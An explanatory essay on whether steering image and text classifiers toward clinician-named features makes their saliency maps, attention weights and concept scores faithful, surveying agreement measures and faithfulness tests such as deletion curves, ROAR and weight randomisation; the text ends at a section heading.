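# Whether steering a model's attention to named features makes its explanations faithful

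## What it means to steer a model towards named features

Steering a neural network towards named features means changing its training, its architecture or the way people run it so that it attends to features that people defined in advance and can put into words. Examples include an irregular lesion margin in a breast scan and a backward-rotated ear on a sheep in pain. People do this partly to improve accuracy and partly to explain the network's decisions. If the network attends to what a clinician would attend to, its explanations might also describe how it decides in the clinician's own terms.

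A classifier that checks CT scans of the head for signs of stroke might return "stroke, 94%" and display the scan with a red overlay on a dark patch of damaged tissue. A clinician who can also see the patch may take the overlay as the reason for the diagnosis. *TrustNet*, a paper on stroke detection in CT images, draws the same inference from heat maps for six scans. Where the maps cover the visible damage, it concludes that the lesion drives the model's decision. Some clinical practices already use such maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst, Harvard's clinical research centre. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, included the map so that participants could judge whether the output came from the right part of the image.

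The clinician may well be right. The overlay alone does not establish it, though, and the reason lies in what the software computes.

### What the classifier computes, and what people read as its explanation

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. During training, an algorithm runs it on examples with known labels, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In ordinary training, nobody specifies which features to use. Anything in the images that correlates with the label can lower the error, including the lettering a machine prints at the edge of the film. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the task.

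The classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A fixed formula turns logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question with logit *z*, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 gives 50%. With several classes, the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to one. The same change in a logit moves the probability less when the probability is near 0% or 100%. If a logit falls from 1 to 0, the probability drops from 73% to 50%, but if it falls from 6 to 5, the probability drops only from 99.8% to 99.3%. Anyone who measures how much a feature matters therefore has to state whether they recorded the logit or the probability.

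The coloured overlay is a saliency map, which gives each part of the input a score, computed from the model, that people read as its importance for the output. The best-known method is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The late layers of such a network produce a few hundred or a few thousand feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how much the logit of the class in question would rise if the values in each feature map rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the grid to get one weight per feature map, takes the weighted sum of the maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023), a grid of 14 by 14 cells covers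 images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, so each cell spans a square about 73 pixels wide.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the network's internal values, not the effect of removing the lesion from the image. A gradient-based heatmap also shows locations without naming features. If a lesion is marked in red, the network could be using its margin, density or size.

An attention layer mixes information between positions, such as the words of a report or the patches of an image. It compares a query vector with a key vector for each position it can draw on, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to one (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022, *Is Attention Explanation?*). The layer then sums the positions' contents in those proportions. A weight of 0.6 on the word "fracture" means that this word supplies 60% of the mix, but the weight doesn't measure how later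 layers use that mix.

A concept score is a number that a model assigns to one named concept. In a concept bottleneck, one network *g* turns the input *x* into a short list of these scores, and a second network *f* makes a prediction from that list alone, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tests this design on knee X-rays, predicting the severity of arthritis from concepts such as "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing". For yes-or-no concepts, the score is a logit, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability that the concept is present. A radiologist can overwrite the score for bone spurs and see whether the predicted severity changes. Language models can also write explanations in sentences alongside their answers.

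Papers use "attention" for both maps and the weights in attention layers, and a finding about one does not carry over to the other. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) call a Grad-CAM map the model's "attention", even for vision transformers, which have separate attention weights. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (2016) derives "attention maps" from the activations of convolutional networks. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* uses "attention map" for the average of five saliency maps.

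### Where the named features come from

Clinical scales are the richest source of named features, because experts have already named them. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary for breast imaging, has set terms for the shape and margin of a mass, such as "spiculated". Dermatologists score moles against checklists of features seen through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, lists borders, pigment networks, asymmetry and variegated colour among the patterns that a reliable explanation should match. PI-RADS, the prostate counterpart of BI-RADS, also specifies which type of MRI image counts most in each zone of the gland. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that a model's reasoning has to correspond to such cues before clinicians can interpret it.

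The scale must then be turned into something a network can use. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) started from a facial scale for pain in sheep. They wrote twelve descriptors (standard phrases for features), four each for the eyes, ears and nose, including a phrase for the relaxed state, and converted each into a vector with a text encoder. Koh and colleagues used ten graded variables that radiologists already assess when they grade a knee. In their other dataset, of bird photographs, the individual annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as black-winged, even when its wings are out of sight. An annotation may therefore describe something the image doesn't show, and agreement with such annotations is partly just agreement about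 the species.

A lesion mask outlines where a lesion is but doesn't specify which of its properties matter. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses a brain tumour dataset of 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with tumour masks drawn by experienced radiologists. Clinicians' gaze is less precise still, because an eye tracker records where a radiologist looks while reading a scan, including at things they go on to dismiss. For text, annotators highlight the words that justify a label. Researchers call these words a rationale, and some now use the term for image masks as well.

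All of these record what people consider relevant. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) observe in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that even an accurate outline may not match the evidence a network uses.

### Agreement, reliance and faithfulness

Agreement is how well an explanation matches human annotations or descriptors. It can be measured by comparing the explanation's map with an annotated mask, for example by computing the share of the map's total that falls inside the mask. The comparison does not use the model's output. Papers also call agreement plausibility, alignment or localization.

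Reliance is how much the model's output depends on a feature. A researcher can measure it without using the model's explanation, by painting out the lesion or pasting the corner marker onto a healthy scan and recording how the output changes.

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the output depends on. It does not depend on human annotation. If the model bases its decision on the marker, a faithful map highlights the marker, whether or not clinicians consider it relevant.

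The main argument for separating plausibility from faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing models. Drawing on earlier work, they use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and they object that many papers conflate the two. (Later papers tend to measure plausibility as overlap with annotations, which is easier to compute than how convincing an explanation is, but not quite the same.) They illustrate the danger with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer, even though the highlights have nothing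 to do with how the system decided.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people could tell whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude correct labels supplied by people, because an explanation should work for the model's mistakes too. Since every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input, they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the graded view.

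An explanation can be faithful to a model without agreeing with a radiologist's judgment. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, an essay on chest X-ray classifiers, discusses a heat map for an enlarged heart. The map is bright around the heart, but also on the word PORTABLE and on the letter that marks the patient's left side. Technicians bring portable machines to patients who are too sick to leave their beds, so the lettering carries information about how ill a patient is. The essay infers that the network has learned this, but the map only suggests it. To confirm it, somebody would have to erase the lettering and run the network again. If the inference is right, the bright lettering is the faithful part of the map, even though a radiologist would reject it.

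With one lesion and one corner marker in a scan, the main combinations are easy to list.

| The output depends on | The map highlights | Agreement with clinicians | Reliance on the lesion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lesion | the lesion | high | high | high |
| the marker | the marker | low | none | high |
| the marker | the lesion | high | none | low |
| the lesion | the marker | low | high | low |
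| both | the lesion | high | partial | partial |

The clinician with the stroke scan sees only what the map highlights. A map that shows the lesion in red is consistent with three of the five rows, including one in which the model ignores the lesion. The mixed case deserves as much attention. Akter and colleagues point out that a heat map can overlap a tumour without capturing all the evidence the classifier uses.

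### The argument for steering, as a chain

The argument that steering makes explanations faithful has three steps. Steering raises agreement between the explanation and the named features. This agreement shows that the model relies on those features, so an explanation that displays them is faithful.

The claim that steering raises agreement between maps and masks is the easiest to check, since many methods train for it directly. Hundal and colleagues, for instance, add a penalty that grows when the map is bright outside the mask and shrinks when it is bright inside. The claim can be tested by comparing how much maps and masks overlap in steered and unsteered models, using images the models have not seen.

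The argument for steering depends mostly on inferring that a model relies on the lesion because its map agrees with the lesion's location. This inference is reasonable but may fail. Software computes the map from the network's own parameters, so training cannot move the map without changing the network, and one natural way to centre the map on the lesion is to make the network use the lesion. But very different parameter settings can produce nearly the same predictions, and in some of them the map may sit on the lesion while the corner marker still determines the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this possibility when they note that training may yield plausible explanations from a model that still relies on shortcuts. High overlap scores cannot rule this out, and neither can high accuracy on ordinary test images if the same marker predicts the disease there too. Researchers have to change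 the inputs, or test the model on images in which the marker no longer goes with the disease.

A model may rely on the lesion and still have an unfaithful map. The map may leave out other evidence, as in the last row of the table, or rank the regions in the wrong order. To test this step, researchers compare the explanation with the effects of interventions. For example, they can remove the regions that the map ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than when they remove others. They can also alter attention weights and concept scores directly. Clinicians' trust in an explanation is evidence about how useful or persuasive it is, but not about any of the three steps.

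Some designs are meant to make part of the chain unnecessary. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán base their first model on the idea that if each facial region builds its representation by attending over clinical phrases, the explanation and the computation are the same, and they then test this. Jacovi and Goldberg would insist on the test, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence like any other. The case is stronger for a concept bottleneck than for most designs, because its final classifier receives only the concept scores and so must depend on them. But the classifier depends on bone spurs themselves only if the score named "bone spurs" tracks them, so Koh and colleagues expect edits to the scores to be meaningful only where predicted concepts match the true ones. A score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage.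 For example, the "bone spurs" score might be slightly higher on images from one hospital, and the final classifier could then use information about the hospital through that score.

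## What agreement with human descriptors shows and leaves open

Measuring agreement takes only an explanation, an annotation and some arithmetic, without running the model a second time. The arithmetic varies between papers, though, and a score means little unless the reader knows what a map with no information about the image would get.

### The measures and their baselines

In the pointing game, researchers find the brightest point of each saliency map and count a hit if it lies inside the annotated region. The score is the proportion of hits. Because only one point counts, a map can score a hit while most of its brightness lies on a corner marker, which is one reason Hundal and colleagues prefer another measure. The score also depends on where objects usually are. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) includes a baseline that always points at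 the centre of the image. On the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of everyday scenes, this baseline scores 69.6%. Grad-CAM scores 86.6% on one of the two networks in the comparison, and an early saliency method scores 67.5%, below the baseline. The baseline drops to 42.4% on a difficult subset, which *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) describes as images where the object fills less than a quarter of the area and a distracting class is also present. On COCO, whose objects are smaller, the baseline scores 27.8%. A score of 70% would therefore barely beat the baseline on PASCAL VOC 2007 but would beat every method in the comparison on COCO.

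The share of saliency mass inside the mask is calculated from the whole map. It is Σ*hᵢmᵢ* / Σ*hᵢ*, where *hᵢ* is the score of pixel *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Papers also call it the energy-based pointing game, relevance mass accuracy or importance mass. A uniform map scores the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so 18% is a strong result for a lesion that fills 2% of a scan but a poor one for a mask that fills half of it. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) studies a network that estimates pulse from video of a face. It uses the skin of the face as its mask, which is a large target, and treats the result only as evidence of anatomical plausibility. Papers handle negative scores, which mark evidence against a class, in different ways. *Studying How to Efficiently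 and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) drops them, while Dembinsky and colleagues count their absolute value, so two studies can report different shares for the same map.

Intersection over union compares the shape of the highlighted region with that of the mask. Researchers choose a threshold, treat everything above it as highlighted, and divide the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. Unlike the mass share, this penalises a map that covers only one edge of the lesion. But the score depends a good deal on the threshold. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) tried 19 thresholds and found that Grad-CAM got its best localization score at 0.05, which highlights all but the faintest parts of the map. Dembinsky and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by computing the overlap at 101 of them and taking the area under the curve. Thresholding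 also discards the order of importance within the highlighted region.

Rank correlation compares the order of the cells in two attention maps and ignores how much weight each cell has, so a map with 90% of its weight on the lesion and a nearly flat map get the same score if their cells come in the same order. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, blurred photographs and asked people to sharpen only the regions that someone would need to answer a question about the image. They reduced these human maps and the attention maps of several models to grids of 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells in each and correlated the rankings. The best model reached 0.264, against 0.623 between different people. An artificial map that was bright in the middle, made without any model, reached 0.458. When they discarded the human maps that correlated positively with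 that central map, the best model fell to 0.114, and a general predictor of eye movements fell from 0.497 to −0.063.

For models with concept scores, the corresponding measure is concept accuracy, the share of annotated concepts that the model gets right. Here the baseline is the majority-class rate. In the sheep data of Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, most ears lie flat and most eyes are open, so a program that always names the commonest state for each region is right 86.9% of the time. Their concept bottleneck scores 80.1%. On that comparison it has learned less than nothing, yet it finds 52.5% of the rotated ears, a sign of pain that makes up only 9.1% of the ear annotations. They therefore recommend balanced recall, which computes the share of cases found for each state separately and then averages over the states. The bottleneck scores 0.563 on this measure. The constant program scores 0.429,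 because it finds every case of three states and none of the other four. (An eighth state occurs once in the data, too rarely to count.)

The score also depends on which map the researchers choose. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report earlier work that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A paper that finds good agreement using Grad-CAM has therefore shown it only for that method, since another method could place the same network's evidence somewhere else.

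### How agreement arises without reliance

All the map measures rest on the assumption that a map explaining a label should overlap the region a person outlined for that label. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* states this assumption explicitly for three localization scores. A network's map can overlap the outlined region even when the network does not use the lesion.

One way is for information from elsewhere to reach the highlighted position before the map is computed. Take an invented network that divides a scan into patches. The lesion lies in one patch and a marker lies in the corner. An early layer copies information between patches, and after training the vector at the lesion's position holds two numbers: *l*, which is 1 if the lesion is present and 0 if it is not, and *m*, which is 1 if the corner marker is present and 0 if it is not. The last attention layer puts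 a weight of 1 on this position and 0 on all others. The classifier therefore receives only the pair (*l*, *m*), and it computes the logit

*z* = 0·*l* + 8·*m* − 4.

| Scan | Attention on the lesion's position | Logit | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| lesion and marker | 100% | 4 | 98% |
| marker only | 100% | 4 | 98% |
| lesion only | 100% | −4 | 2% |
| neither | 100% | −4 | 2% |

On the original scan, the pointing game records a hit, all the attention mass lies inside the mask, and intersection over union is 1 if the mask has the outline of the patch. Yet painting out the lesion doesn't change the model's answer, while erasing the marker flips it. The attention weight correctly shows that the last layer reads only the lesion's position, but it is a mistake to treat the vector stored there as a description of the lesion alone. A map that traced the gradient back to the pixels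 would have highlighted the corner containing the marker.

Real networks also mix information this way, although usually less neatly. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) introduces a gradient-based measure of how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position, and uses it to count the positions where some other word contributes more than the word at that position. In convolutional networks, one cell of a late feature map depends on a wide area of the image, its receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) therefore calls it dubious to project such a cell back onto the matching spot in the image, as networks that classify by comparing image parts with learned examples often do. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) tests the same family of networks for this problem by altering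 the pixels outside the highlighted region, with noise or grey, and checking whether the match with the learned part changes. If the highlighted region is the real source of the match, the match should hardly change. The sheep bottleneck has a milder form of the problem, because its facial regions exchange information before the model scores them, so the eye score depends partly on the ears and nose.

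A map may also describe a component that hardly affects the output. In Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán's first model, each facial region has an appearance vector, and the model adds to it a second vector built from the clinical phrases that the region attends to. The appearance vector alone is enough to predict pain, so training puts little pressure on the model to use the second one. The ear's map looks clinically sensible because a fixed rule makes an ear always attend to ear phrases, and the weights within those phrases are nearly uniform. Deleting a whole phrase from a region changed the logit by about 0.0001, while the logits themselves ranged up to about 10. Language models have many attention heads per layer, each with its own weights, which people often average into a single map. The average counts a head that barely affects the answer as much as one that determines it. *Learning to Attribute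 with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) cites findings that such averages are an unreliable guide to which words influence the output.

Sometimes the shortcut also lies inside the lesion's outline. In CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes, the combination of geometric objects determines the class. As *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) explains, the large cubes of class 1 are all grey in the training images but take any colour in the test images. A network that has learned to look for grey will produce a map that covers the cube, which is where an annotator would want it. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) reports that an ordinary convolutional network has particular difficulty with this colour shortcut on the test set. To expose the fault, somebody has to recolour the cube, because painting it out would remove its shape and colour together. Dembinsky and colleagues build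 a similar case by tinting whole images according to their class, to imitate the differences in appearance that scanners and hospitals introduce. The tint covers the object too, so a network could rely on it even if its map highlights nothing outside the mask.

Finally, maps can agree with human descriptors without being faithful when agreement is itself the training target. Hundal and colleagues steer their maps with a penalty based on masks, then compute intersection-over-union scores using masks from the same datasets. The test images are new to the network, so a high score does show that it has learned to place its maps on objects in general. But training can lower the penalty through any parameter change that works, whether or not the decision changes with the map. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have used adversarial manipulation to produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible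 changes to the prediction. Steering isn't intended to do this, but the manipulation shows that a map can change without a matching change in the decision. Dembinsky and colleagues found that some steering methods raised agreement more reliably than they changed reliance. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Hundal and colleagues seem aware of this problem, since they test faithfulness separately.

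### When agreement is evidence of reliance

Listing these possibilities does not show that any given network uses the marker. A high score is evidence that a network uses the lesion only to the extent that such networks score well more often than networks that use the marker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of lesion-using networks and 30% of marker-using networks score well, and that the two kinds were equally common beforehand. A high score then raises the probability that a network uses the lesion from 50% to 75%. If a training penalty for brightness outside the mask changes those rates to 95% and 85%, a high score raises the probability only to about 53%. The disagreement is therefore about how often marker-using networks produce good-looking maps. People who trust overlap scores believe this is rare, and that belief is more reasonable when nobody trained the network to produce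 such maps.

It is also more reasonable if the map has passed a faithfulness test on the network in question. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets the demanding standard that an explanation should identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. If a map comes close to that standard and lies on the lesion, then the output depends on something in the lesion's region almost by definition. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) offers a partial example. Its Grad-CAM maps cover the signing hand, and over 200 test images, deleting pixels in the order of the map lowered the predicted class's probability about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random, so the predictions do depend on the hand. Attention weights can pass such a test as well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the weights of each head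 as separate inputs and learn from deletions how much each should count. The resulting scores perform on par with methods that need many deletions for every text.

Complete annotations matter most when researchers compare two networks. If the mask contains all the valid evidence, a higher mass share means the second network's map gives less weight to what is irrelevant to the task. If the mask omits some valid evidence, the rise may instead mean the second network has stopped using some of what was omitted. Even with a faithful map, complete masks and no training on the score, agreement is evidence that the network relies on a region, but it doesn't show which features in that region the network uses.

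Training a model's saliency maps to agree with human annotations makes the agreement score uninformative about whether the model relies on the annotated features, though it may still rely on them. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a vision-language model whose training rewards saliency maps that align with annotated regions. Compared with the base model, this model lost more accuracy when noise was added to the foreground and less when it was added to the background. Its reliance therefore seems to have shifted in the intended direction along with its maps. The evidence for that shift comes from the noise experiment and doesn't depend on how much the maps overlap with the annotations.

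### Why disagreement need not be a fault

A low score is just as ambiguous, partly because the annotations can be incomplete or inconsistent. In an early version of their experiment, Das and colleagues did not tell people the correct answer. Asked how many players were visible, someone might sharpen a region with two players, answer "two" and never uncover the third. A model that correctly used all three would disagree with that person's map. People also disagree with each other. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four annotators marked the words that mattered in samples from several text datasets. Their agreement was high on one dataset, moderate on two and generally low on the others, though these are rough estimates because all four annotated only three samples per dataset. A model can't match annotators much better than they match each other, unless it matches one of them in particular.

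Valid evidence often lies outside the outline. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) warns that detectors may use an object's surroundings, which would make localization scores less useful. The sign-language study found this with a second method, Grad-CAM++, whose maps fit tightly around the fingers and look better than the broader Grad-CAM maps. When the researchers showed the network only the region that Grad-CAM++ highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because the network draws on the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Scoring the maps against a mask drawn around the fingers would have favoured the less faithful one. In Akter and colleagues' study of brain scans, accuracy on pituitary tumours stayed above 94% although the map's brightest point seldom fell inside the tumour. They decline to infer from this whether the network used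 something else.

Evidence can also be redundant. If a sheep in pain has both a rotated ear and a partly closed eye, an annotator will mark both, while a network may need only one. Discussing their own maps, Das and colleagues note that people can often still answer the question when random pixels are blacked out, so there is no single smallest region needed to answer it.

Erasing the image content outside the mask can show that a network uses it, but not whether the network should. Erasing either the word PORTABLE on a chest film or the tissue around a tumour may change the output, and deciding which of them is relevant to the diagnosis requires someone who knows the disease.

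## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something and comparing the effect with what the explanation predicts. They usually change the input and record the model's output, but some tests change the training data or the network's weights instead. Most disagreements about these tests concern whether the change did only what the researchers intended.

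### Removing the highlighted part, or keeping nothing else

The simplest scores come from work on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, use two of them. Let *p* be the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full input *x*, and let *r* be the part that the explanation highlights. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

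sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives a scan a 0.90 probability of disease. A researcher paints the highlighted region grey and the probability falls to 0.30. She then restores that region, paints everything else grey and gets 0.85. Comprehensiveness, the drop from hiding the highlighted region, is 0.60. Sufficiency, the drop from keeping only that region, is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so both results are good. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that the probability rose when she hid the region that supposedly explained the prediction.

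Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose an image has two lesions, and a model answers 0.90 if it finds either one and 0.10 if it finds neither. If a map highlights only one lesion, removing that lesion changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0, but keeping it alone is enough, so sufficiency is a perfect 0. If the model instead needs both lesions to answer 0.90, the same map scores 0.80 on each measure, which is good for comprehensiveness and bad for sufficiency. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use the either-or case to criticize removal tests in general, because whichever feature the researcher removes first looks useless.

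Most explanations give each word a score, so testing them by removing the important words requires a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues average over several, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They also score a random ordering of the words, which matters because the same score can be good for one model and poor for another. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for the random ordering, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on many altered copies of the text. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 0.081, 0.105 and 0.437, so attention scored only slightly above the random ordering. Yet attention matched the human rationales better than LIME or gradients did on five of the seven datasets. All the explanations within a dataset came from the same model, so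 differences between models can't explain these results.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses two tests that need no cut-off. The deletion test sets pixels to a constant value, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability of the predicted class as it proceeds. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

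Suppose removing a quarter of the pixels lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, and removing the remaining quarters one at a time lowers it to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The area under the curve is about 0.27. If another map of the same image produces 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.05, the area is about 0.63. Both curves start and end at the same values, and only the order of removal differs.

Scores from different papers can seldom be compared directly because the test procedures vary. Some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. It computes this score with two kinds of perturbation because earlier work found such scores sensitive to these settings.

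For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time over 20 steps and records whether the predicted label flips. With this measure, a larger deletion area is better, rather than a smaller one. The measure also ignores changes in probability that don't flip the label. In a two-class task, it records a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 but not a larger fall from 0.90 to 0.55.

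Iterative Removal of Features (IROF) removes whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. As Akter and colleagues describe it, the software divides the image into regions, ranks them by their average score on the map and removes them in that order while recording the class probability. They used 70 regions per image, and a higher IROF score is better. Removing regions avoids scattering isolated grey pixels across a scan, which can disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the lesion. However, the test is coarser, because a region that contains half a lesion and some healthy tissue gets one score for both.

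### What replaces the missing part

If the researcher blurs the highlighted region of the earlier scan instead of painting it grey, the probability falls from 0.90 to only 0.70. Comprehensiveness drops from 0.60 to 0.20, although she has changed neither the network nor the map.

The 0.20 from blurring may be too low. Petsiuk and colleagues found blur unsuitable for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains. A grey patch adds something new to the image. They give the example of an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas, which a classifier may take for a balloon. Part of the 0.60 may likewise be the network's reaction to a grey shape with sharp edges. Painting a patch of the same size elsewhere on the scan would give a rough estimate of the size of that reaction, provided the network doesn't use that part of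 the scan too.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common ways to define a feature's absence. A researcher can set the feature to one fixed reference value, such as grey; fill it with values drawn from a reference distribution, such as other scans, and average the predictions; or average the model's predictions over cases that share everything still visible. The second and third methods agree in general only when the features are independent, but the parts of a scan depend on each other. For example, if a lesion is hidden but the swelling around it remains visible, most scans with the same swelling will have a lesion in the middle, so the third method largely puts the lesion back.

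The choice of replacement affects which explanation methods score well. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using one image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. It tried 11 replacements, including noise, constant values, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much that someone could pick a replacement to favour a particular method.

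They also prove that the problem exists for a linear model, so it isn't caused by the complexity of deep networks. For the model 2*a* + *b* with inputs *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, setting *a* to zero changes the output by 2 and setting *b* to zero changes it by 5, so *b* matters more. But adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1 when it is added to *a* and 0.5 when it is added to *b*, so *a* matters more. In their proof, multiplying each gradient by its input is one of the optimal methods when inputs are set to zero, while the plain gradient is optimal when uniform noise is added.

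### Inputs unlike the training data

A half-grey scan is unlike any image the network was trained on. If the network's confidence falls, the grey may have removed evidence it was using, or the network may handle such images badly. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from the nearest training image in the network's representation. Replacements that removed more information also moved the images further away, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

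This problem affects insertion more than deletion. Picard and colleagues found that on average 80% of the insertion score came from images outside the normal range, because the test begins with an image that is all replacement. Insertion ranked methods fairly consistently across replacements, but they attribute this to methods earning their score by quickly bringing the image back into the normal range. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the originals, but its rankings were less stable. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion, because that test starts from the real image. According to the paper, insertion favours spread-out maps, which restore more secondary evidence early, while sharp maps do better on deletion. A disagreement between the two tests may therefore reflect how spread out the maps are.

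One reply is to use a generative model to fill the deleted region with something realistic. Picard and colleagues test this idea on a well-known case, a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, but when the researcher deletes it, the generative model paints in more snow. The predicted probability of a husky hardly changes, so the faithful map fails the test. Realistic filling works best when the network relies on the object and not the background, but whether it does is often what the test was meant to find out.

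Researchers have proposed using a replacement image that is empty for the particular network. They optimise the image until the values entering the last layer are close to zero, which leaves the network no evidence for any class. Most of the ordinary replacements they checked, when shown on their own, led the network to predict some class confidently. The optimised image removed more information while staying closer to the training data. But each network needs its own image, so a researcher comparing two networks has to test them with different replacements. The optimiser also may not find the best image.

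Reporting several protocols is easier and more honest, though it may leave the reader without a verdict. Combining protocols into one number doesn't remove the difficulty. Blücher and colleagues designed a combined score, SRG, to give consistent rankings, but Picard and colleagues tested more methods and replacements and found that the rankings still varied somewhat. A high score also applies only to the sequence of altered images used in the test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes this point about insertion, where a high score means that the retained pixels are enough to produce the answer along one particular path. The paper therefore optimises maps directly for the insertion curve and then examines the hidden computation that produces the score.

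### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to avoid testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. Researchers rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method, replace the top-ranked pixels (say, 10%) with a constant, and train a new network on the altered training images. They repeat this for larger fractions and record the accuracy on the altered test images each time. If accuracy falls faster than it does when pixels are removed at random, the method found informative pixels.

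ROAR requires a lot of computation. Comparing five methods at five fractions means training 25 networks, before any repeats. ROAR also tests these retrained networks rather than the one that produced the explanation. Zhou and colleagues object that a retrained network can switch to a different feature and stay just as accurate. Suppose the original network uses only a corner marker, and the map correctly highlights it. After the researchers remove the marker from every scan, the new network learns to recognise the lesion and matches the old accuracy. ROAR would then rate the marker as unimportant, although the original network used nothing else. ROAR measures whether the data still contain a usable signal, so it is a good test of a dataset but only an indirect test of a given network.

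### Randomising the network's weights

Another approach changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) progressively replaced a network's learned weights with random values and recomputed the saliency map for the same image. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. A map that barely changes mostly reflects the image, for instance by tracing the edges of objects. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which removes any real relationship between the images and their classes.

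Randomisation tests can disqualify a method but cannot establish that its maps are faithful, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong region. Zhou and colleagues report that methods which pass these tests do poorly on the team's own test. Randomisation tests can also be slow to compute, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used only 100 images for them, compared with 1,000 for its insertion and deletion scores.

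### Datasets with a planted cue

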